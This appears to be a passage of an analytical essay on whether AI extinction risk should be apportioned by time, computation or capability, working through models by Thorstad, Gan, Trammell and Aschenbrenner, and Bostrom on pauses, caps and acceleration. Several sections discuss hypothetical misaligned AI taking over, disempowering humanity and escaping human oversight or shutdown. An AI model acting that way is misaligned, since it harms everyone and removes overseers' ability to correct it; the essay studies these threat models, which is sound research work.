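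To believe that the risk is substantial now and that the future will still be long and valuable, most people would therefore have to believe that this is a time of perils and that the risk will later drop. If computation keeps growing, the risk per operation has to drop much more than the risk per century. Suppose the risk falls from 20% to 0.1% per century while computation per century grows a thousandfold. The hazard then falls by a factor of about 220 per century and about 220,000 per operation.

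There is one way to avoid this requirement, which is to be unsure whether computation is dangerous at all. Suppose there is a 50% chance that operations are harmless and a 50% chance that a present century's worth of them carries a cumulative hazard of 0.5. The risk this century is then

0.5 × (1 − e^(−0.5)) ≈ 20%,

while the chance of lasting survival is about 50%. The true hazard per operation never changes, but a forecaster's estimate of it falls as people survive, because each safe period makes it more likely that operations are harmless.

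This is probably the best defence of the idea that all operations are equally dangerous, but it doesn't support the share rule. In the example, this century has about 39% of the total extinction risk even if it has only one ten-billionth of all future computation. If the next century has ten times as much computation as this one, it has nearly all of the remaining risk.

### Doubts about the time of perils

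Thorstad accepts that a time of perils would make it extremely valuable to reduce the risk now, if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. Suppose the risk is 20% per century during the dangerous period and 0.01% afterwards. If the period lasts two centuries, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160 centuries. The same cut is worth three centuries if the period lasts twenty, and a tenth of a century if it lasts fifty, because people would then be very unlikely to reach safety anyway.

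He doubts that the risk will fall so far or so soon. People who think the risk is high usually blame powerful new technology, and future technology will probably be even more powerful, so by their reasoning the risk should rise.

The risk might fall because humanity becomes wiser. Carl Sagan thought that our power had grown faster than our wisdom, and Ord hopes that civilisation will become more patient, prudent and united. Thorstad finds these hopes too vague to justify such a large fall in risk. He estimates that if the world's countries united, a large country's government would have to consider at most twenty times as many people. Even if governments then cared twenty times as much about preventing extinction, the increase would be orders of magnitude too small.

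Economic growth might also make people safer. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they may spend more on safety. In a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, this can drive existential risk towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but points out that the danger in the model comes from consumption, while most people who worry about AI think it comes from technology. Safety research can also create new dangers. For example, tools for deflecting asteroids from the Earth could also direct them towards it. The model also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, but each country would rather leave the spending to others.

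The later model by Trammell and Aschenbrenner avoids the objection about consumption, because its hazard depends directly on technology and policy. As technology advances, the best policy is to give up a larger fraction of possible consumption for safety, which may keep the cumulative hazard finite and so make lasting survival possible. They conclude that there are good reasons to believe in a time of perils, though they say people have defended the idea "surprisingly little". Their result still depends on governments choosing policy well.

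Thorstad's third possibility is settling other planets. This would help against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the existential risk from natural causes over the next century at 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 6 from all causes. A superintelligent AI that had taken over the Earth would be unlikely to leave a colony on Mars alone.

Thorstad's doubts about each of these routes to safety are persuasive, but they don't support a constant risk per operation, because more advanced technology could make each operation more dangerous. Humanity's long survival also shows that the risk must have been far below 20% per century for most of our history, so anyone who accepts that figure for this century already believes the risk has changed a lot. That makes a second large change less surprising, although the first isn't evidence of whether the second will raise or lower the risk.

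In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside another possibility, that AI itself ends the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity that can manage the risks. He says this raises too many questions about AI to deal with in the same paper. But this possibility matters most for the timing of AI risk.

### Lasting stability through AI

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI would make it possible to build institutions that pursue a fixed set of goals for at least millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

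Such an institution would first need to remember its goals. People have always relied on teaching and writing, which lose information over time. With AGI, an institution could store whole minds and ask them about new situations. Digital error correction, which uses redundant data to find and repair damage, could keep these minds almost unchanged for billions of years. Copies in many places would protect them from local disasters.

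The institution would also have to keep acting on its goals. An AI system's values might drift as it learned about the world. For an important decision, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original system, which would not have had time to drift. It could also consult many copies with slightly different experiences and follow the majority. Majority voting works well against random drift, but not against a flaw that all the copies share.

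Finally, the institution would need to defend itself. If it began with most of the world's economic and military power, it could build loyal AI systems that far outnumbered everyone else. It would then have the resources to watch for anyone building weapons of mass destruction or a rival institution. The main remaining threats would be alien civilisations, eventually running out of usable resources, and physical events affecting the whole universe.

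An institution with an even chance of lasting a million years would have about a 0.007% risk of failing in each century. If it protected people for as long as it lasted, the risk per century after the time of perils would be slightly lower than the 0.01% in Thorstad's most favourable cases.

The computers that run such an institution might do an enormous number of operations, and their work would make people safer. The share rule can't represent this, because it gives every operation the same positive share of the risk, whether the operation helps to build a dangerous weapon or to detect one.

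However, *AGI and Lock-in* is mainly about what is feasible rather than what is likely. Its argument about dominance assumes that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution. People would also have to learn how to give AI systems the goals they intend. If they keep building more capable systems without learning this, humanity could be permanently disempowered. A lasting institution with bad values could itself be an existential catastrophe.

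Stability makes it less likely that extinction risk will build up over all future computation, even if the outcome is bad. If people give a stable institution the right goals, they become much safer. If a hostile AI becomes equally stable, humanity may die out soon afterwards. In either case, most of the risk comes before or around the time the world becomes stable.

A defender of the share rule could reasonably argue that each operation might still add to the danger until the world becomes stable, which might take a while. *AGI and Lock-in* doesn't claim that stable institutions would be possible as soon as AGI arrives. But this defence applies only to computation done before the world becomes stable, which could be a tiny part of the total.

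### Four ways to survive

People could also survive without a single dominant institution. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne start from the premises that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. People survive if either premise is false, and the paper describes four ways this could happen over the next few thousand years. Survival here means avoiding extinction, near-extinction, and a state in which people can no longer make meaningful choices. Living under an AI government that leaves people free in their personal lives would count as survival.

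The table lists the four survival stories. The last column is an inference about what each would mean for the timing of the risk.

| Story | Why people survive | Risk from later computation |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful | Very low, however much there is |
| Cultural plateau | People ban research into extremely powerful AI | Depends on whether the ban lasts |
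| Alignment | Powerful AI systems have goals that don't lead them to destroy humanity | Low once people have created such systems |
| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable dangerous AI systems | Continues for as long as dangerous systems exist |

A technical plateau is a problem for the share rule only if it is low enough that computers keep doing more of the same harmless work. Cappelen and colleagues note that millions of AI systems with roughly human abilities could threaten humanity if they controlled weapons and large parts of the economy. This is one of the better arguments that risk follows computation, because the danger would come from the number of systems, and more computation would allow more of them. Cappelen and colleagues wouldn't count a plateau at that level as survival, since they require one that keeps AI from ever becoming able to destroy humanity.

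Under a cultural plateau, the main danger is that the ban fails. A ban could cover only AI more powerful than today's, all machine learning, or even programming languages. Cappelen and colleagues think that a serious accident might persuade people to adopt one, as the Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships. However, none of their examples of learning from accidents has restrained a technology for a thousand years. If support for the ban fades with time, it is natural to measure the risk in years. Cheap computing could also make the ban easier to break, because a training run that once required a large company might eventually be within reach of a small group. That is a good reason to count computation, but the risk would then depend on how much computing power a lawbreaker can obtain, and most of the world's operations don't affect that.

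In the alignment story, most of the danger comes when people create powerful systems and find out what goals they have. The systems needn't be benevolent for people to survive. They could be interested only in mathematics, or leave for space without harming anyone. But Cappelen and colleagues argue that the danger would continue after such harmless systems were built, because companies would go back to developing ones they could use. Each new kind of system would carry its own risk, so the risk would depend more on the number of attempts than on the amount of computation.

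The oversight story fits the constant-hazard rule best, because powerful systems with dangerous goals continue to exist and people have to catch every one that tries to destroy humanity. Suppose that oversight has a 1% chance of failing per century. It then has about a 74% chance of lasting 3,000 years. With ten times as much computation and the same risk per operation, that chance falls to about 5%, so the reliability of oversight has to improve at least as fast as computation grows.

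AI could help people improve oversight, but Cappelen and colleagues expect safety and danger to advance at uneven rates, so oversight might fall behind for a while even if it did well on average. They also expect researchers to respond to a good safety record by building more powerful systems. These are sensible reasons to think computation would remain dangerous for a long time. Someone who expects people to survive through oversight therefore has more reason to estimate the risk by counting operations than someone who expects them to survive through alignment or because AI capabilities plateau at a low level.

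### Computation after people are gone

The share rule also divides by all future computation, even though an operation can contribute to human extinction only if people are still alive and it can harm them. AI systems might continue computing for billions of years after everyone has died. Counting that computation would make this century look safer by reducing its share of the total.

A made-up example shows how large the error can be. Computers do one unit of computation this century and eventually do 1,000 units in total, whether or not people survive. There is an 80% chance that people survive throughout and a 20% chance that AI kills everyone during the first four units, then does the rest of the computation on its own. If AI does kill everyone, each operation in those four units is equally likely to be the fatal one.

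| What the forecaster divides by | This century's share | Extinction risk this century |
|---|---|---|
| All future computation | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| Computation while people are exposed, averaged over both futures | 5.1% | 1% |
| Computation while people are exposed, in the future where they die out | 25% | 5% |

If we leave out computation done after people are gone, this century's share is still 0.1% if people survive, but it rises to 25% if they don't. The probability-weighted average is 5.1%, about fifty times the original share. Multiplying this average by the total risk of 20% gives a risk of 1% this century.

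Even that is too low. Extinction happens in only one of the two futures, and humanity's long life in the other doesn't affect when it happens. The risk is the 20% chance of the future with extinction multiplied by its 25% share, which gives 5%, or 250 times the risk from the original share rule. The share rule works with an average share only if the amount of exposed computation doesn't depend on whether people survive, and in most extinction scenarios it does.

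The constant-hazard rule handles part of this problem better, because humans can go extinct only once and later operations don't affect the result. But a forecaster who derives the hazard per operation from a total risk still has to spread that risk over the right amount of computation. A total risk of 20% implies a 5.4% risk this century if it is spread over four exposed units, but about 0.02% if it is spread over 1,000.

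It isn't always clear which computation people are exposed to. In one version of the alignment story, AI rules the Earth and keeps people in something like a wildlife refuge. They remain exposed to its computation for as long as it rules, though the risk may be low if its goals are stable. In another, people escape to planets that don't suit AI systems, and computation on Earth may no longer threaten them. An institution like the one in *AGI and Lock-in* could protect people even with a huge amount of computation going on around them.

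The best way to fix the share rule is to divide only by the computation done while people are in danger. But the forecaster then has to judge how long the danger will last, which is a large part of what the rule was meant to avoid. If the dangerous period in the example contained forty units of computation instead of four, this century's risk would fall from 5% to 0.5%.

If the dangerous period is short, it matters much less whether the risk is spread evenly over years or over operations. Suppose the danger lasts three years and computation grows 2.5-fold a year. The repaired share rule puts 10% of the risk in the first year, 26% in the second and 64% in the third, compared with 33% in each if every year is equally dangerous. The estimates for the first year differ by a factor of about three, whereas dividing by all future computation can make them differ by a factor of billions.

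## A worked model with computation, capability and safety research

If the danger from AI lasts only a few years, we can model it month by month. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) does this for one AI company during the takeoff period, the time between AI that automates AI engineering and AI that surpasses human experts in every field. Gan assumes that at full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% probability of catastrophe, so we can't use the model to estimate how dangerous AI is. But computation, capability and safety research each have their own equation, so we can see how closely the risk follows the computation.

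### The equations

The company's computing capacity, K, doubles every six months. After t months it is

K(t) = K₀ × 2^(t/6),

where K₀ is the capacity at the start. That is fourfold growth a year and eightfold growth over the 18 months, somewhat faster than the 2.5- to 3.3-fold yearly growth of the world's AI chips. Capacity grows at this rate whatever the company does, even if it pauses its research.

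At full speed, the company uses 45% of its capacity to serve customers, 50% for capability research, which makes its AI more powerful, and 5% for safety research. Capability, F, is an index that runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at the end. It rises at the speed

dF/dt = φ(F) × √(xK),

where x is the share of capacity used for capability research. Because of the square root, eight times as much computation makes research only about 2.8 times as fast. The function φ(F) is how productive research is with the help of an AI of capability F, and it rises tenfold over the period. Together, these effects make research 28 times as fast at the end as at the start. The company needs about 15 months for the first half of the index and only three for the rest.

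Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, at the rate

dS/dt = σ × y(s), with y(s) = ½ + ½√(s/5%).

Here s is the share of capacity used for safety research, and σ is the safety yield, the protection gained in a month when s is 5%. Half of that protection comes from what the company learns by studying the AI it already runs, which takes no extra computation. If the company put all its capacity into safety research, it would gain protection only 2.7 times as fast as it does at 5%.

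The rate of learning depends on the share of capacity used for safety, not on the number of safety operations. A company that always uses 5% of its capacity for safety does eight times as many safety operations a month at the end of the period as at the start, but learns no faster.

Capability and safety knowledge together determine the hazard rate per month:

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S).

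The function h(F) is the state hazard per month of having an AI of capability F in use. The function k(F) is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, and multiplying it by the speed of progress gives a monthly hazard. If we leave out safety knowledge, a slower company faces more state hazard in total because it spends longer at each level of capability, but its total step hazard is the same.

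The factor e^(−S) represents the protection that safety knowledge provides. Adding 0.69 to S halves both hazards and takes about eight months at the usual share. In the main version of the model, knowledge gained by studying a weak AI protects people just as well from a much stronger one.

Added up over the full-speed takeoff period, λ gives a cumulative hazard, H, of 1.386, which corresponds to the 75% probability of catastrophe.

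Computing capacity doesn't appear in the hazard equation, so the state hazard is the same whether the company runs a thousand copies of its AI or a million. This choice is debatable, because Gan explains state hazard by saying that an AI in use has repeated opportunities to cause harm, and a million copies would presumably have more of them. However, copies that share the same flaws are not independent risks.

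It also means that the company can reduce the risk without doing less computation. In one of Gan's calculations, the company moves capacity from customers to safety research, mostly early in the period. Total computation doesn't change, and the company reaches every level of capability on the same date, but the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. If every operation were equally dangerous, the probability would stay at 75%.

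### Where the 18 months and the 75% come from

Gan took both numbers from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for regulation that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in August 2026. One proposal would limit the risk that each AI company may create, as judged by independent assessors. To illustrate this, the group imagines that the assessors expect an 18-month takeoff period with a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover at full speed, or about 40% with the limit in place. It gives these numbers "for the sake of example" and says that it is highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of controlling AI.

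Other people's estimates are much lower than 75%. Gan cites a group of forecasters who put the chance of takeover by misaligned AI at 25% by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. Gan treats 75% as the upper end of a range and also works through a case with 25%. The timing is the same in both cases, because a lower total risk reduces the hazard in every month by the same proportion.

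*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) defines the catastrophe as a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI, so the 75% is not a probability of extinction. The AI Futures Project describes the result of a takeover as permanent disempowerment and "possible extinction". The model doesn't include the chance that such an event kills everyone.

Even a takeover is hard to date. The AI Futures Project suggests several possible markers, from when a company's chief executive can no longer switch off its data centre to when more than a billion people are dead. The choice makes a large difference when counting operations. If people lost control at the end of the takeoff period and died out six months later, the company's computers would do more operations in those six months than in the previous 18 months.

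### The last three months

The last three months of the takeoff period are very different depending on what we count. They are 17% of the time, but they contain about 33% of the computation:

(2^3 − 2^2.5) / (2^3 − 1) ≈ 0.33.

They also contain about half of the gain in capability and, in the model, about 75% of the cumulative hazard. The table below shows what each percentage would mean for someone who expects a 75% risk over the whole period. The figures are illustrative calculations, except for the shares of capability and hazard in the model.

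| What the hazard builds up with | Share of hazard in the last 3 months | Probability of catastrophe in the first 15 months |
|---|---|---|
| Months | 17% | 69% |
| Operations | 33% | 60% |
| Capability gained | 50% | 50% |
| The model's own hazard curve | 75% | 29% |

Counting doublings of capacity would again give the same result as counting months. If capacity grew only 2.5-fold a year, the last three months would contain 27% of the computation instead of 33%.

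In the model, the danger is concentrated later in the takeoff period than the computation is. At full speed, the monthly hazard is 0.0047 when the period begins and 1.20 when it ends. If the hazard stayed at its final rate, the chance of a catastrophe within a month would be about 70%. The hazard grows about 255-fold while capacity grows only eightfold, so an operation at the end is about 32 times as dangerous as one at the start.

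The 75% share of the hazard comes from Gan's choice of the functions h and k, so it is not evidence that the real danger will come so late. At full speed, these functions make the hazard per unit of capability triple over the first half of the index and triple again over the second, so the second half contains three times as much hazard as the first. (The 75% probability of catastrophe is a separate assumption.) The AI Futures Project says only that the early stages of takeoff might carry less risk than the later ones, and doesn't say how much less. If each unit of capability were equally dangerous at full speed, the last three months would have about half of the hazard.

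A forecaster who accepts everything in the model except the shape of this curve could therefore reach very different conclusions about the first year. The model does show that steady growth in computation can come with a much more sudden rise in danger, if AI speeds up its own development and stronger AI is more dangerous.

### A twelve-month pause

In Gan's model, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 40% if the company stops improving its AI for a year at the start of the takeoff period, keeps 5% of its capacity on safety research, and then resumes development at the pace it would have had without the pause.

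The calculation has two parts. During the pause, the company's AI is still in use, so the state hazard continues. It starts at only 0.00235 a month, because the AI is still fairly weak, and falls as safety knowledge grows, so the whole year adds just 0.018 to the cumulative hazard. By the end of the pause, S is 12 × 0.0861, or about 1.03, higher than it would have been. This multiplies all the later hazard by e^(−1.03), or about 0.36. The total is

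H = 0.018 + 0.356 × 1.386 ≈ 0.511,

and 1 − e^(−0.511) is 40%.

Gan calculated the safety yield of 0.0861 from the 40% figure, so the model's 40% result is not a prediction. The figure comes from the AI Futures Project, which gave it as the risk that might remain if independent assessors limited each company's risk, not as an estimate for a pause. Gan treats that policy as equivalent to a year's pause in which computing capacity stays level, and calls this a modelling assumption.

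The pause has the opposite effect if every operation is equally dangerous. If the machines keep running and multiplying during the year-long pause, they do 3/7 as much computation as in the whole full-speed takeoff, so the pause alone adds about 43% of the full-speed cumulative hazard. When development resumes, the company has four times as many machines, so the next 18 months add four times the full-speed hazard.

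A third possibility, between these two, is to keep the model's step hazard but make the state hazard grow in proportion to the number of operations, on the grounds that more copies of an AI have more chances to do harm. The table compares all three. Only the 75% and the 40% come from Gan's calibration, and the other results are illustrative.

| Source of the danger | No pause | Pause, capacity stays level | Pause, capacity keeps doubling |
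|---|---|---|---|
| Gan's model | 75% | 40% | 40% |
| Same model, but state hazard grows with operations | 75% | 40% | 72% |
| Every operation equally dangerous | 75% | 81% | 99.8% |

Doubling capacity during the pause makes no difference in the original model, because the company can repeat its planned progress with a smaller share of its machines and the rest do no harm. If state hazard grows with operations, nearly all the benefit of the pause disappears, even though safety research is just as productive as before. The benefit of the pause therefore depends heavily on whether running more copies of the same AI is more dangerous, and the calibration provides no evidence about this.

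The model and the constant-hazard rule also give different results when safety research achieves nothing. Suppose the company pauses for a year at the start, then goes back to using half of its capacity, now four times as large, for capability research. It gets through the later levels faster and spends less time with its most dangerous AI. Gan finds that the faster progress reduces cumulative hazard by 0.201 and the pause adds only 0.028, so the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 70%. Under the constant-hazard rule, which treats every operation as equally dangerous, the probability would rise to about 93%.

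The pause lowers the risk only if it starts before about month 12.8. If it starts later, the company spends the year with an AI that is already dangerous, and the risk goes up. The result also assumes that the step hazard is proportional to speed. If rushing makes each step more dangerous, catching up after a pause could cancel out the gain.

### A different safety yield

The 40% depends heavily on the safety yield, and as Gan points out, nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the danger. The illustrative figures below show the results of a pause with level capacity at different yields, with the full-speed probability kept at 75%.

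| Safety yield compared with the main scenario | Probability of catastrophe with a 12-month pause |
|---|---|
| None | 76% |
| A quarter | 67% |
| Half | 57% |
| The same | 40% |
| One and a half times | 27% |

Keeping the 75% fixed means assuming that AI is less dangerous to begin with when safety research is less productive. If we keep the dangers h and k fixed instead, a lower yield also makes the full-speed path more dangerous, because the company does some safety research on that path too. In Gan's calculations, halving the yield then raises the full-speed probability from 75% to 93.5%, and a yield of zero raises it to 99.6%.

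The best time to pause also depends on how the yield of safety research changes and whether its results stay useful. If the yield is constant and the knowledge never goes out of date, a pause at the very start reduces the risk most. If the company moves its capability research capacity to safety during that pause, the probability of catastrophe falls to 15%. But safety research might become more productive as AI improves, and methods that work on weak systems might fail on strong ones. If the yield triples over the takeoff period and half of the early knowledge becomes useless, the best time to start is month 9.2. Pausing then leaves a 27% risk, which is only slightly lower than the 30% left by pausing at once.

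### A slower takeoff

Gan repeats the main calculations with a takeoff period of 36 months, again fitting the model so that the probability of catastrophe is 75% at full speed and 40% with the pause. The safety yield this requires is almost unchanged.

In the slower version, the danger is still concentrated near the end. By calculation from the model's equations, the last three months contain 8% of the time, 30% of the computation, 42% of the capability gained and 68% of the hazard. Assuming that risk is proportional to computation therefore still places the danger later than assuming it is proportional to time, but earlier than the model does.

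Other results are more sensitive to the assumptions. If safety research achieves nothing, a one-year pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by 2.3 percentage points, compared with 4.7 in the 18-month version. If half of the early safety knowledge becomes useless and the yield is constant, the best time to begin a pause moves from month 2.1 to month 21.3.

The 36-month case may be too short to represent a slow takeoff. Gan reports forecasts for the length of this period with medians between 9 and 18 months, but their 90th percentiles range from 3.6 to 15.5 years. The model would need changes to cover such a long takeoff, because capacity that doubled every six months for 15.5 years would grow about two-billion-fold, which is hard to believe given the cost of chips and data centres.

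### Danger after the takeoff period

The main version of the model also assumes that the danger ends when AI surpasses human experts in every field. Gan's suggested reason is that an AI this capable, if people still controlled it, could help make its successors safe. That may be true, but it is a large assumption for anyone interested in timing, because it rules out any risk from later computation.

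In an alternative version, state hazard continues after the takeoff period and falls only as safety knowledge grows. The total probability at full speed is still 75%, but by Gan's formula about 83% of the cumulative hazard comes after the takeoff period and only about 13% in its last three months. The claim that three quarters of the danger falls in those three months therefore depends on whether the hazard continues after takeoff, as well as on the shape of the hazard curve.

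In this version, the risk is still not proportional to computation. After the takeoff period, safety knowledge halves the hazard every eight months. Computing capacity more than doubles in that time, so the hazard per operation falls about fivefold. People would have a fair chance of surviving an unlimited amount of further computation, as long as safety research continued to progress at that rate and nobody built a more dangerous kind of AI.

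## What follows for delaying, speeding up or limiting AI

The same policy can make extinction from AI more likely or less likely, depending on how the risk builds up. Suppose that people need five more years of development to make advanced AI safe, that the total risk until then is 20%, and that the danger then ends. Suppose also that the rate of computation doubles every year, as it has for a long time. The table gives the total risk if people delay development for two years, cap the rate of computation at today's level, or develop AI twice as fast. All the numbers are illustrative.

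| Risk builds up with | No change | Two-year delay, computing keeps growing | Cap, safety still takes five years | Cap, safety takes as many operations as before | Development twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 20% | 27% | 20% | 86% | 11% |
| Operations | 20% | 60% | 2.5% | 20% | 3.3% |
| Doublings of all computation to date | 20% | 27% | 9% | 20% | 11% |
| Steps in capability | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

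During the delay, people stop improving AI, but computers keep running and multiplying. The dangerous period lasts seven years instead of five and contains seven doublings instead of five, so the risk rises from 20% to 27% if it scales with years or with doublings. The period also contains about four times as many operations, which raises the risk to 60% if every operation is equally dangerous. If the danger comes only from making AI more capable, the risk stays at 20%, because people take the same steps two years later.

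The 60% figure depends on what the computers do during the delay. If people did the same operations two years later, the risk would stay at 20%. To lower it, they would have to run fewer operations before AI is safe or make each operation safer. Safety research during the delay might make operations safer, but with four times as many operations, it would have to remove about three quarters of the hazard per operation to keep the risk at 20%.

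The effect of the cap depends on what makes AI safe. If AI becomes safe after people have thought about it for five years, the cap removes almost 90% of the operations in that time. That removes nearly all of the risk if risk scales with operations. But safety might require a fixed amount of computation, perhaps for experiments on large models. At today's rate, that computation would take about 45 years. The risk would still be 20% if it scales with operations or doublings, and 86% if it scales with years.

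The last row assumes that people take every dangerous step despite the cap. A cap low enough to stop them from building the dangerous systems would avoid the risk while it lasted.

Developing AI twice as fast lowers the risk in three of the four rows, provided the speed comes from better ideas. If it came from performing the same operations in half the time, the risk would stay at 20% in the rows for operations and doublings. In the last row, the risk would rise above 20% if rushing made each step more dangerous.

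Someone who holds the share rule as a prior can't use it to produce a table like this, because the prior fixes the total risk in advance. In the three-decade example, an agreement to cut the third decade's computation from 90 units to 10 would, under the rule, raise the first decade's risk from 0.2% to 1%. Anyone who wants to judge a policy needs a view about what causes the danger.

### The area under the hazard curve

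Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that faster technological progress often lowers the chance that an existential catastrophe ever happens, even though it brings dangerous technology sooner. They plot the hazard rate over time, so the area under the curve is the cumulative hazard. In their simplest model, the hazard rate depends only on how advanced technology is. Faster progress shortens the time spent at each level of technology without changing the hazard rate there, so the curve becomes narrower but no taller, and the area under it shrinks. A sudden ten-year jump in technology would remove the area for the ten years skipped.

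In this model, the jump makes lasting survival more likely if the area under the curve is finite. If the area is infinite, catastrophe is certain with or without the jump. People could still easily conclude that the jump had made things worse, because it might also take them straight to a more dangerous level.

Stopping progress permanently is the worst choice in this model, because the hazard then stays at its current level. If it stayed at 0.1% a year, the figure Trammell and Aschenbrenner use for the present, the chance of catastrophe within a thousand years would be about 63%. They also imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The yearly hazard might be lower than today's, but people would have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs again, and enough repetitions would presumably end in catastrophe.

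However, any realistic acceleration has only a small benefit. In the main simulation, people have about a 65% chance of lasting survival. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points, because the hazard in the skipped years is low.

The simple model gives no reason to expect the hazard ever to fall. For that, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a planner who can give up some consumption for safety. If A is the level of technology and x the fraction of possible consumption that people keep, the hazard rate is

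δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β,

where δ̄ sets the overall level of danger, and α and β are positive. Better technology raises the hazard and sacrifice lowers it. They assume that β is greater than α, so a society that kept its consumption fixed and spent all its new wealth on safety would become safer.

At first the planner gives up nothing for safety, and the hazard rises with technology. Once people are rich enough, the planner starts spending on safety and the hazard falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a pattern economists have described in which pollution rises and then falls as a country develops. Acceleration also helps because a planner who expects faster growth has a more valuable future to protect and therefore spends more on safety today.

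The hazard falls fast enough for lasting survival only if the value of extra consumption shrinks quickly as people get richer. The simulation meets this condition, but the hazard still falls slowly. It starts to decline about 25 years from now, and by the formula it eventually falls by only 0.4% a year, so it would take about 170 years to halve. A takeoff period lasting a year or two would end long before growing wealth made much difference, so this result is weak support for speeding up AI in particular.

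A more direct problem with applying the result to AI is that the model speeds up every technology together, including the ones that protect people. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show what can happen when protection doesn't keep pace, using a hazard equal to A multiplied by a safety factor that falls as 1/(1 + t)², where t is time. If A grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the cumulative hazard is 2 and the chance of lasting survival is about 14%. If A grows as (1 + t)^1.5 while the safety factor stays on its old schedule, the cumulative hazard is infinite and catastrophe is certain. The exponents 0.5 and 1.5 are illustrative. A policy that speeds up AI without speeding up the work of controlling it looks much more like the second case.

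If the hazard depends only on the level of technology, getting through a dangerous period in half the time halves the area under the curve of hazard over time, however high the peak is. A higher peak is therefore a stronger reason to hurry. A commenter in the EA Forum discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth* agrees that speeding up can reduce this area, but suspects that it doesn't if the peak is high enough, as it might be for AGI. That is wrong under the assumption above, but it could be right about AI if waiting would lower the peak, or if most of the danger comes from the act of building AGI.

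Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider that last possibility, a transition risk. Without a policy response, acceleration can then raise, lower or leave unchanged the total risk, depending on how strongly speed affects the hazard.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that, with good policy, acceleration can reduce even this kind of risk once people are already making sacrifices for safety, because one sacrifice can protect against several dangers at once. For example, monitoring wastewater for new diseases makes every virology experiment under way safer, so it costs less per experiment when the experiments happen together. They admit that their equation exaggerates this effect, which doesn't apply to safety equipment that every laboratory has to buy. They describe the effect of acceleration on transition risk, the case most relevant to AI, as ambiguous.

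Trammell and Aschenbrenner also say that their argument is not a case against regulating risky technology, since growth in their model makes people safer partly by bringing strict regulation sooner. In the December 2025 version of the paper, they conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". That is a reason not to stop progress forever, but it doesn't rule out temporarily delaying one dangerous technology.

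If every operation is equally dangerous, passing quickly through a level of technology is safer only when computers do fewer operations along the way.

### When to launch superintelligence

Even someone who agrees that delay would reduce the risk from AI might think its harms outweigh that benefit. Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease and asks when people should undergo it. He counts only the interests of people now alive and leaves future generations for another paper.

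The simplest version of his model has two main inputs. Without superintelligence, people now alive have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence goes well, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and life expectancy rises to about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone, launching immediately gives people longer lives on average than never launching if

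(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

or x is below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence extended life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

People can also wait while safety research makes the launch less dangerous. The table gives some of the waiting times that Bostrom calculates would maximise the life expectancy of people now alive.

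| Yearly reduction in launch risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A single formula, derived from the model's assumptions, reproduces these results. Let m₀ be the yearly chance of death before the launch, here 1/40, and m₁ the chance afterwards, 1/1,400. If safety research reduces the launch risk at a continuous rate s, people should launch once the risk has fallen to

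p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + s).

If the risk falls by 10% a year, s is about 0.105 and p* is about 19%. Someone who starts with a risk of 20% therefore waits only eight months, and someone who starts with 5% doesn't wait at all.

The result depends most on the decision to count only people now alive. About 2.5% of them die each year in the model, which counts heavily against waiting. For someone who cares mainly about whether humanity survives, the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes counts against waiting, but ordinary deaths don't. If that risk is 0.1% and drops to almost zero after a successful launch, p* is about 0.9%. With the same initial risk of 20% and the same safety progress, the best delay is 29 years instead of eight months. Bostrom notes that his earlier work showed that very long delays can be best on this view.

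Other assumptions change the results less. Discounting future years of life at 3% a year lengthens the eight-month delay to 2.6 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, the best choice is to launch at once. Old, ill and poor people have less to lose and less time to wait, so Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off favours an earlier launch.

He also suggests that safety researchers might make faster progress once they can study the actual system instead of weaker ones, at least for the first year or so. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is therefore to develop AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it widely. In the main version of Gan's model, where safety research is equally productive throughout, the best time to pause is at the start. Nobody has measured how the productivity of safety research will change,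 so the best time to pause remains uncertain.

Bostrom writes in his working paper that it is "clear" that people now alive can expect longer lives if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon, but in the LessWrong version he calls this only "plausible". "Plausible" is more appropriate because the claim depends on medicine that doesn't exist and on the risk of launching superintelligence, which nobody knows how to estimate. The claim also leaves out the interests of everyone who might be born later, who would lose the most from extinction.

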